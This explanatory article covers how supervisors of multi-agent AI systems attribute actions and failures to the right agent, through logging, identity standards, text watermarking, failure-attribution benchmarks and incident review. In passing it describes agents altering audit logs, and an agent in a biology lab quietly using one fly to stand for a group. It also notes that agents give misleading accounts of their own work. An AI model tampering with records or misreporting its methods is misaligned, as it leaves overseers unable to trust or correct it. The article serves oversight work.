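The approval field should say "nobody" when nobody approved the action. If it is blank, the supervisor can't tell whether the action went unapproved or the program failed to record the approval. Similarly, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that proving human oversight to regulators requires evidence of a named reviewer and what that person had the authority to decide, and that an organisation chart isn't enough.

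The log also needs to record the supervisor's actions. If it had shown that she added the instruction for Deployer to skip the trial run, the engineer wouldn't have spent an afternoon looking for a fault in Deployer. The log also needs provenance, which is the recorded origin of a text, file or decision and the changes made to it since. With provenance for the plan to store customers' email addresses, the auditor could see that the addresses were already in Planner's first draft and that the supervisor changed only the storage period, the access rules and the wording.

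### How records lose the agent

Logs sometimes attribute an agent's work to its supervisor. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), systems often log an agent's request to another program as if the user had made it. If Deployer uses the supervising engineer's login, her name will appear on the line she wrote to skip the trial run, but also on every change Deployer made to the live site. The proposed remedy is a token, a digital pass that names both the person who gave the authority and the agent that used it. One common token format already has a field for this, called "act", short for actor.

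Shared accounts cause a similar problem. If all four agents use one build account, the supervisor can't tell from the log which of the four took an action, and can't cut off one agent's access without cutting off the other three. NIST, the US standards agency, argues that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates them. A brief search found no survey of how many companies let their agents share accounts.

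A log can name the right agent without showing how the task reached it. Suppose the supervisor asks Planner to free some disk space. Planner has Coder list the unused folders, then tells Tester to delete everything on the list, which wrongly includes the sample invoices. The entry for the deletion correctly names Tester, but the mistake was Coder's. To find it, the supervisor has to follow links from the deletion to Planner's request and then to Coder's list. *Authorization Architectures* recommends recording the whole chain of delegation as it stood when the agent acted, because the final token may not show it. Where several companies' agents work together, the Singapore Consensus makes whoever runs the orchestration layer responsible for keeping their records consistent.

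Reusing an agent's name causes another problem. If the company replaces Tester with an agent on a different model and keeps the name, a search for "Tester" returns both agents' track records mixed together. The permanent ID in the table prevents this, as long as nobody reassigns T-07 to another agent.

Agents may also be able to change the log. Coder edits files all day, so if the log is an ordinary file in the project folder, Coder could alter it while tidying up, without any intent to deceive. An attacker who had taken control of Coder could do so on purpose. *Authorization Architectures* recommends storage that accepts new entries but no changes, together with a chain of hashes. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text, and in practice any change to the text gives a different code. In a chain, each hash also covers the one before it:

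$$h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here $e_i$ is entry number $i$, $H$ is the hash function, and $\|$ joins two pieces of text. If Coder changes entry 40, the entry no longer matches its stored hash. Coder could replace hash 40 as well, but then hash 41 would be wrong, and so on to the end of the log. An agent with full control of the file could recompute all of these hashes, so the program should regularly copy the latest hash to a place where no agent can write. Even then, the chain can't reveal an action that the program missed or an entry that named the wrong agent from the start.

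### Finding the author from the text alone

Text can also leave the system without its record, as when somebody pastes an agent's paragraph into an email. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose a method for such cases called implicit execution tracing (IET), which puts a different statistical signal into each agent's choice of words. It works as follows:

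1. Each agent gets a secret key, and a trusted auditor keeps a register of which key belongs to which agent.
2. A language model writes by scoring every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and drawing one at random, with higher scores more likely. IET nudges these scores slightly up or down, in a pattern that depends on the agent's key and the text just before.
3. Later, the auditor takes the bare text and tries every key on it. For each token $j$ and agent $a$, the auditor computes $x_j(a)$, which measures how strongly that agent's pattern favoured the token.
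4. One token proves almost nothing, so the auditor averages each agent's scores over a window of $w$ tokens, normally 64, starting at token $t$:

$$\text{average for agent } a = \frac{x_t(a) + x_{t+1}(a) + \cdots + x_{t+w-1}(a)}{w}$$

5. In a passage that Tester wrote, Tester's average is clearly positive and the other agents' averages are close to zero. The auditor looks for places where the leading agent's margin over the runner-up shifts, marks these as boundaries, and assigns each segment to the agent with the highest score.

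Nian and colleagues tested IET on conversations among four, five or six agents, with 484 samples for each number of agents and each way of organising them. The table gives the share of tokens that each method assigned to the right agent.

| Method | Four agents | Six agents |
|---|---|---|
| Even guessing | 25% | 17% |
| GPT-5 mini, given only the text and the number of agents | 31–32% | 19–21% |
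| DeepSeek-V3.1, given the same | 28–30% | 20–22% |
| Statistical comparison with a profile of each agent | 75–76% | 73–77% |
| Two older watermarking methods, with one key per agent | 82–84% | 74–81% |
| IET | 86–87% | 82–83% |

The two language models did little better than guessing, so a supervisor probably couldn't identify the agents by asking a chatbot which one wrote what. IET beat the better of the older watermarks by only 2 to 7 percentage points, so most of the benefit comes from having any signal in the text.

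In a second test, a language model read transcripts of failed tasks and tried to name the agent at fault. It was right 35% to 54% of the time when the transcripts included the agents' names, and at most 4% of the time when they didn't. With IET, its accuracy without names rose to between 22% and 24%. The signal didn't significantly reduce the agents' scores on arithmetic and school mathematics, but each test had only 100 problems, so a drop of several points could have gone unnoticed.

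Short messages will probably be hard to attribute. "Tester switched off the login test" is about seven tokens long. If the scores of individual tokens are independent, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the square root of the number of tokens, so seven tokens give about a third of the ratio of a 64-token window ($\sqrt{7/64} \approx 0.33$). Rewriting also weakens the signal. Translating the text into Chinese and back reduced accuracy by about 5%, even though the auditor already knew where each segment began and ended.

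The method also assumes that every agent applies its key honestly, and Nian and colleagues do not consider attempts to remove or forge the signal. Only someone who controls how the model picks its words can add the signal, so a company that rents its agents would depend on the supplier to do it. IET is most useful when several organisations want to trace each other's text without sharing private logs.

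Even a perfect result identifies only the agent that wrote the words. If Planner writes "Coder switched off the login test", the sentence carries Planner's signal, so tracing it doesn't show who switched off the test. When Planner rewrites Tester's report for the evening summary, Tester's signal largely disappears.

### Standards for identity and tracing

No finished standard covers all of this yet. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) describes a possible NIST project on applying existing identity standards to agents. One proposed use case is software development and deployment, which is what the four agents in the invented case do. But the paper consists mostly of open questions, such as whether an agent's identity data should be permanent or last only for one task, and how to make logs tamper-proof.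 It also does not cover agents from untrusted outside sources.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session in November that still described the demonstration project as planned. The project's page at the NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, lists it as "Soliciting Comments" (*Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). NIST has also begun a series of blog posts on the subject. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argues for a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. In September, NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, which matter for attribution because anyone who steals Tester's token can act under Tester's name.

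In August, US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the government also had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of its own AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, offers a common format for recording what programs do. It records each operation as a span and links the spans into a trace of the whole job. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists separate fields for an agent's unique identifier and its readable name. It doesn't specify whether a restarted agent keeps its identifier, so a company must set its own rule and may need an extra field for the instance. In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still had "Development" status, so the format could change. By June, the project had moved its AI fields to a separate repository.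 A company that uses the format now should record which version it followed, or its searches may later miss entries with older field names.

PROV is much older. W3C, which sets standards for the web, finished it in 2013 as a general way to describe where things come from. It links entities, such as a file, to the activities that produced them and the agents responsible, and it can show that one agent acted on behalf of another. For example, it can record that an edit turned the old version of the login test file into the new one, and that Tester made the edit on behalf of Planner, which acted on behalf of the supervisor. This makes PROV better than a plain list of events for recording the delegation chain and the history of the email plan. But *Authorization Architectures* warns that such links take more resources to record and search at scale than any other part of a log, so a company might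 keep them only for plans, permissions and anything on the live site.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) says such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that its operation can be traced. *Article 19* (activeMind.legal) requires the provider to keep these logs for at least six months, and *Article 26* (the European Commission's help site) requires the same of the organisation that uses the system. Each duty covers only the logs that the provider or user organisation controls, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

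These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

The Act also gives no specific guidance on which data to record, as the aai-institute notes. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, for which Article 12 sets a minimum that includes the times of use and the people who verified the results. Article 12 doesn't explicitly require a log to distinguish between the agents inside one system. A company could therefore keep detailed logs for six months, and its supervisor might still be unable to find out whether Coder or Tester acted. The four agents in the invented case maintain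 an online shop, which probably isn't a high-risk use, so the company would need its own reasons to keep a good log.

### Privacy and storage

A record for one supervisor needs little storage. If the four agents together take 100 actions a day, they produce 12,500 entries in six months, or 125 working days. At two kilobytes per entry, that is 25 megabytes. If each entry also includes everything the model had read before it acted, say 400 kilobytes, the total rises to five gigabytes. That still fits on a phone, but the increase would matter to a company with thousands of agents.

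Privacy is harder to deal with, because the inputs are often the most revealing part of an entry and can contain customers' details, passwords or private messages. An earlier version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* required any tool that captures prompts and answers to let people turn the capture off, partly for privacy. But without the inputs, the supervisor may never learn that Coder deleted a folder because it was following an instruction on a web page.

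If the audit trail copies the error log whenever an agent reads it and keeps the copy for six months, the supervisor's 30-day limit on storing customers' email addresses achieves little. Deleting the addresses from the audit trail would break its chain of hashes. The program can avoid both problems by storing long inputs separately, with their own deletion dates, and keeping only a reference and a hash in the audit trail. After 30 days the addresses are gone, but the audit trail still shows which agent read the error log and when.

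A complete record also shows when the supervisor approved each request and how long she took, which her employer could use to rate her work. The employer should decide who may read those entries before it starts collecting them.

### Why a good log doesn't replace memory

Even if the log always names the right agent, the supervisor's memory still matters whenever she doesn't check the log. She makes many decisions on the spot, and she has a reason to open the log only if she doubts what she remembers.

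Suppose that in one week she makes 20 decisions that depend on which agent did something, and has the wrong agent in mind for six of them. She checks the log only when she feels unsure, which happens for two of those six, so she acts on the other four false attributions even though the log names the right agent for each. If she is wrong $n$ times and checks a proportion $c$ of those cases, she still acts on $n(1-c)$ errors, even with a perfect log. Better logging doesn't raise $c$. Relying on her doubts may not raise it much either, because people's confidence about whose idea something was is a poor guide to whether they are right. If her doubts were unrelated to her errors, she would have to check two thirds of all her decisions to catch two thirds of the mistakes.

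A false memory can also mislead her search. If she believes Coder switched off the login test, she may filter the log by Coder. She finds that Coder edited a test file at 10:46, takes this as confirmation and closes the log. The entry is accurate, but it is about the payment tests. She would be safer searching for the login test file and checking which agents changed it, though she would still have to read the results correctly.

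The objection is still useful, because some decisions needn't depend on her memory. If the program makes her open the original entry before she changes Coder's permissions, as suggested earlier, she will find Tester's name there. The program could also show each agent's confirmed errors from the past month when she decides whose work to review, so she doesn't have to rely on Coder's reputation.

Other decisions are made too quickly for such a step. A colleague might ask her in the corridor whether Coder can be trusted with the customer database, or three messages might arrive at once when she has time to read only one properly. In both cases she decides from memory, and nobody records that she relied on it.

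### Does recording something weaken memory for it?

A log might even make a supervisor's memory worse. In *Google Effects on Memory*, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) had people type trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would save the statements later recalled fewer of them than those who believed it would erase them. Schooler and Storm (2021) found the same difference, but only when people had reason to think the computer saved reliably. So a supervisor with a more reliable log may remember less without it.

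Eskritt and Ma (2014), in *Intentional forgetting*, tested something closer to source memory. They used the card game Concentration, in which players have to remember what the cards are and where each one lies. Some people studied the cards beforehand, while others made notes, which the researchers then unexpectedly took away. Both groups remembered the cards about equally well, but the note-takers remembered fewer of the positions. They seem to have relied on their notes for the detail that was hardest to remember and easiest to write down. A supervisor might treat an agent's name the same way, remembering that the login test is off but relying on the log for which agent turned it off.

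Relying on a record can also help. *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (Storm and Stone, 2015) found that people learned a new list of words better if they had first saved the previous list on a computer, presumably because they no longer had to keep it in mind. A supervisor who trusts the log may likewise have more attention left for the next message.

The people in all these experiments typed the statements, wrote the notes or saved the files themselves, so they knew what the record contained. A supervisor, however, may barely think about a log that is filled automatically while she does other work, in which case it might not affect her memory at all. A company could check this with the surprise memory test described earlier. It would remind only half its supervisors in the morning that the log records every agent's name, then test them all the next day without access to the log.

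## Tracing a failure to the agent that caused it

Even when a log names the right agent for every action, a supervisor still has to work out which agent caused a failure. Suppose that on 24 March she asks Planner to make delivery free from 1 April. Planner tells Coder to set the delivery charge to zero but leaves out the date. Coder does so, Tester confirms that the charge is zero, and Deployer publishes the change that afternoon. By the next morning, the shop has taken 140 orders without charging for delivery.

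The log shows that Deployer published the change, but not whose action caused the failure. Planner is a better candidate than Deployer, because the other three agents followed the instructions in Planner's message. Responsibility is a separate question, because someone has to answer for the lost money and an agent can't. That might be the supervisor, who approved Planner's task list, or whoever designed a task form with no space for a date.

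A supervisor can therefore correctly remember that Deployer published the change and still restrict the wrong agent. Holding the right person responsible requires knowing what people had the time and authority to do, which a log of agents' actions may not show.

### Correcting the wrong thing after a loss

In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) looked for this kind of mistake in a naval battle game. They analysed 26 players, who each divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. Every minute, a defence AI and an offence AI each suggested how many aircraft to send, and the player had 30 seconds to decide. Each player played six games of up to seven minutes.

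Scores depended heavily on when players sent out their defenders. Sending them late and a few at a time worked best, whereas the defence AI's strategy was to send several as soon as enemies arrived. The timing of attacks mattered less. But after a bad game, players who had attacked early often attacked late in the next one, even if they kept the same defence. After a good game, they were more likely to keep attacking early. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players misjudged which decisions had made them lose, and so which adviser's suggestions to change.

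This conclusion is inferred from how people played. The analysis doesn't include the players' answers to questions about which AI had misled them. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players may have thought their defence was too weak and held back attackers as a reserve. If so, they suspected the right part of the game but chose a poor remedy. Players who had sent out defenders immediately and in batches also changed their overall strategy fairly often after a loss, so they didn't simply ignore defence.

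The "best" strategy was only the one that scored highest in these games. Nobody played with a single adviser, so the experiment can't show whether having two made it harder to find the cause. The results also don't require forgetting, since a player could remember which AI made each suggestion and still not know which suggestion caused the loss.

Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso, cited by Parakh and Feigh, found that people tend to share responsibility for good outcomes between humans and AI but blame bad ones on a single party. If supervisors do the same, they may stop looking once they have found one agent to blame. In the delivery example, four agents and a person handled the request before it went wrong, so a supervisor who stopped there could miss others who contributed.

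### What counts as the cause

Working out which agent, at which step, caused a task to fail is called failure attribution. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests how well AI can do it. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) gives its size as 184 logs of failed multi-agent runs, 58 from hand-built systems and 126 from automatically generated ones. Each log comes with a label for the responsible agent and for the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success:

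$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{the run succeeds if someone corrects step } t\,\}$$

In the delivery example, at least two corrections would have worked. Planner could have included the date, or Deployer could have waited until 1 April. Planner's step came first, so under this definition Planner made the decisive error.

*CoEvo-RSI* describes the decisive error differently, as the step "at which the failure becomes unrecoverable". Read literally, this description points to Deployer, because any of the agents could still have caught the missing date until Deployer published the change. The choice of definition can therefore change which agent gets the blame, even when everyone agrees on the facts.

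The earliest correctable step is usually more useful for deciding whose instructions to change. If Planner keeps dropping dates, fixing Deployer will help only with the errors that reach Deployer. The last recoverable step is more useful for deciding where to put a final check. *DeFA* (2026), which proposes another attribution method, notes that some runs in a newer benchmark have several acceptable answers.

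People also disagree when they use the same definition. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems. For each run, three people with software backgrounds independently marked the earliest step that the record showed was worth correcting. All three chose the same step in 74% of the runs, and at least two agreed in 96%. A fourth person then reviewed the evidence and made the final choice. These reviewers had practised together on other runs and shared guidelines, so two colleagues at a company would probably agree less often.

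### How well AI finds the responsible agent

The first automated methods did poorly. When the Who&When benchmark came out in 2025, the best method named the right agent about 54% of the time and the right step about 14%. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) lists the three strategies the benchmark introduced, in which a language model reads the whole log at once, goes through it step by step, or repeatedly picks the half of the remaining log that it judges to contain the error.

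Scores have improved since then. By June 2026, Wizwand's *who and when* page, which collects published results, listed best scores of 61% to 73% for naming the agent and 36% to 43% for naming the step in a finished run. The ranges cover different parts of the benchmark and different test settings, so they are only a rough guide to progress. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still found markedly lower accuracy for steps than for agents with every method it compared.

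Finding the faulty step may not always require a large language model to reason over the log. In *StepFinder*, Zhu (2026) describes a smaller system that scores each step for signs of error. It located the faulty step more accurately than the language-model methods Zhu compared it with, and took 79% less time than the fastest of them.

Who&When has only 184 logs, and its labels depend on people's judgement of what would have happened. *Who&When Pro* (2026) has 12,326 failed runs. To make each one, it replays a successful run exactly up to some point, inserts an error, and lets the run continue. *Who&When Pro* keeps only the runs that then fail, according to *ReCast* (2026). The agent and step responsible are known from where the error was inserted.

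Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones because they interrupt a run that was going well. A natural failure may come from several small misunderstandings, none of which would have mattered alone. *CoEvo-RSI* reports that methods already score near the maximum on the new benchmark's single-agent runs, so it uses only multi-agent runs, 1,750 in total. This suggests that much of the remaining difficulty comes from how agents affect one another.

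A supervisor could use such a tool to decide where to look first. If it identifies the right agent in 70% of failures, it does much better than picking one of four at random, but it still identifies the wrong agent in the other 30%.

### Reading the log herself

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) examines how well people can check an agent's work from its trace, a record of its plans, actions and screenshots. Each of its three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The traces came from Magentic-UI, a system that carries out tasks in a web browser.

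In the first study, people ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them found the right answer. In another task, according to the trace, the agent had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed this, although the cart on the screen held only two.

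The second study compared three ways of summarising a trace. People spotted 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the displays, so this ranking is tentative. The reasons people gave for accepting wrong answers are more informative. People often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, even though the agent had carried out one of the steps incorrectly.

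For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full trace and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new people each judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Result | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
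| Average confidence when they missed one, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The accuracy figures amount to 35 and 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new display didn't help them catch more errors. Its two extra correct judgements came from people no longer rejecting correct answers. It also made people more confident about the errors they missed.

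With 12 people, these differences are uncertain, and the new display may have saved no time. The researchers also wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. That may explain some of the false confidence.

These people were checking one agent's work and didn't know whether anything had gone wrong. A supervisor reviewing an incident knows that something failed, which should make her more suspicious. But she also has to work out which of several agents caused the failure, and a tidy display could make her more confident in the first plausible suspect without making her more accurate.

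Several agents also produce more text to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which five agents worked on one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They exchanged 90 messages, and their log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

Passi and Singh also did fieldwork in a computational biology lab that was testing how well agents do routine research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its figures fell within the accepted range, so they would have passed a check of the output alone. When the researchers reviewed the agent's steps, they found that it had used a single fly, whose speed happened to be close to the average, to represent the whole group.

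Reading the agent's steps revealed a failure that wasn't visible in the result. The agent could use the same shortcut next time with a less typical fly. Asking the agent about its method might not have revealed the shortcut. Passi and Singh warn that agents' own explanations can be wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

### Testing a suspected step

A supervisor can test a suspicious step by correcting it and running the task again. If the run now succeeds, the step looks like the cause. *DoVer* (2025) automates this by proposing a faulty step or agent, editing the step, rerunning the task and comparing the result with the original. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) similarly argues that blaming a failure on an agent's history requires a run in which that history was different.

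One successful rerun is weak evidence, however, because agents don't behave the same way every time. Luan and colleagues reran each of 54 successful tasks three times without changing anything. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. They also reran their 536 failed tasks up to three times without any correction, and 6.9% succeeded at least once.

A rerun can even succeed without fixing the problem. In one task, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. They didn't find the weather data in the original run, which failed. A plain rerun gave the accepted answer of 30%, but the agents still hadn't found the data and acknowledged that they had relied on general historical patterns.

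To make the test fairer, Luan and colleagues built a system called SymTrace that records every model answer and tool result. During a replay, it feeds these back to the agents until they reach the chosen step. Everything before that step stays the same, so a different result can't come from an earlier agent making a different choice. The agents run live from the chosen step onwards.

They then compared several ways of repairing the 536 failures:

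| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Correct a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Rerun the whole task unchanged | 3 | 6.90% |
| Correct a step that showed signs of error | 1 | 20.15% |

Correcting the last step hardly ever worked, so it is risky to blame the agent where a failure surfaces. The comparison isn't perfect, because the method in the bottom row also gave the agents specific advice about the suspected error. Its improvement could come from choosing a better step, giving better advice, or both. Another limitation is that all the runs used the same language model.

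Even the best method failed about 80% of the time, so an unsuccessful correction doesn't rule out the suspected agent. The correction may have been badly worded, or another agent may have made a second mistake later. Conditions outside the system can also change. In one replay, Wikipedia's server rejected a request it had accepted during the original run.

A supervisor should therefore compare corrected runs with uncorrected ones that start from the same point. The effect of correcting step $t$ is

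$$\Delta_t = P(\text{success} \mid \text{step } t \text{ corrected}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{step } t \text{ unchanged})$$

Suppose the correction makes no difference and every run has an even chance of success. A single corrected run would then succeed half the time, and the supervisor would wrongly think she had found the cause. If she does three runs with the correction and three without, the chance that all the corrected runs succeed and all the unchanged ones fail is $0.5^6$, or 1 in 64. Six runs are worth doing for a failure that cost real money, though perhaps not for every small mistake.

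The test also needs a clear definition of success. In the fruit fly case, the original run had already produced acceptable figures, so there was no failed result for a rerun to fix. The researchers would have had to define success as using the right method and check for that in each rerun.

### A procedure for reviewing an incident

The following procedure combines these findings with the earlier ones on memory. Nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

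1. **Write down the recollection.** Before opening the log or reading anyone else's account, including an AI tool's, the supervisor notes which agent she thinks acted, which she thinks caused the failure, and how sure she is. She also notes whether she saw the action or only read about it. Since writing down one suspect may make her look for evidence against it, she should add a second possible explanation.
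2. **Open the log.** She searches for the file, price or page that went wrong, and not for the agent she suspects. She then compares the log with her note, which also gives her a record of how often her memory is right.
3. **Find the earliest suspect step.** Starting from the failure, she follows the links between entries backwards. At each step she asks whether the agent acted sensibly on what it had received. If its input was already wrong, she goes back further. The best suspect is the earliest step at which good input led to bad output.
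4. **Test the correction.** In a private copy of the system, she replays the run up to the suspected step and compares corrected runs with unchanged ones. If the failure was serious, a colleague who hasn't seen her note should choose a suspect independently.
5. **Assign responsibility.** She, or preferably someone who wasn't involved, works out which people could have prevented the failure and who has to put it right.

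The third step works best when one mistake passes along a chain, and less well when two agents each do something reasonable that causes trouble only in combination. For example, Coder might rename a file while Tester is still using the old name. Here neither agent had bad input, and the fault probably lies in how Planner coordinated them. Testing several corrections, including one to the order of the work, would help to check this.

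For the final step, Passi and Singh say that effective oversight requires people to know enough about the system, see enough of what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to intervene in time. A reviewer can ask whether the supervisor met each of these conditions while the failure was still preventable. If she didn't, holding her responsible would make her what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent.

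Passi and Singh also recommend that companies decide in advance who may stop an agent, withdraw its credentials, demand a rerun or challenge its output. Otherwise the review may correctly diagnose a failure that nobody is authorised to act on.

### Free delivery, a week early

On the morning of 25 March, the supervisor learns about the 140 orders. Before opening the log, she writes: "Deployer published free delivery too early. I saw its message yesterday. I'm 80% sure it's Deployer's fault. Otherwise, Coder set the wrong date."

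She then searches the log for the delivery charge and works backwards from Deployer's release. In time order, the entries are:

| Time on 24 March | Who acted | What they had to work from | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:05 | Supervisor | The sales team's plan | Asked for free delivery from 1 April |
| 09:12 | Planner | Her request, including the date | Wrote a 12-line task list without the date |
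| 09:20 | Supervisor | The task list, and her own knowledge of the date | Approved the list |
| 10:30 | Coder | A task to set the charge to zero | Set it to zero |
| 11:10 | Tester | A task to check that the charge was zero | Confirmed that it was |
| 15:30 | Deployer | A finished change that had passed its test | Published it |

She remembered correctly that Deployer published the change, and she did see the message. But Deployer, Coder and Tester had no way of knowing about 1 April. Going back, she finds that Planner was the first to receive the date and leave it out, and that she gave her own approval eight minutes later.

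An engineer replays the run three times in a private copy of the shop without correcting anything, and free delivery starts too early every time. When he adds the date to Planner's task list, the delivery charge stays in place until 1 April in all three replays. The same happens in three replays where he instead tells Deployer to hold the release until 1 April. The tests confirm that either correction would have prevented the failure. Planner's error is the decisive one because it came earlier.

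The supervisor can't tell from one run whether Planner does this regularly, so she looks up the last 20 requests that included a date. Planner dropped the date from four of them, and in the other three cases somebody had noticed in time. She changes Planner's instructions so that every task includes the original request, and leaves Deployer's permissions as they are. If she had acted on her first impression and made Deployer ask her before every price change, its approval requests would still have reached her without the date.

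Her manager considers who is responsible. The supervisor is partly responsible because she knew the date and could have rejected the list. But the approval screen didn't show her original request beside Planner's version, and three other requests were waiting when she approved it. The manager had chosen that screen and set her workload, and he takes responsibility for both. He has the screen changed and arranges for the shop to cover the lost delivery charges. The mistake is listed under Planner's name in the agents' error records.
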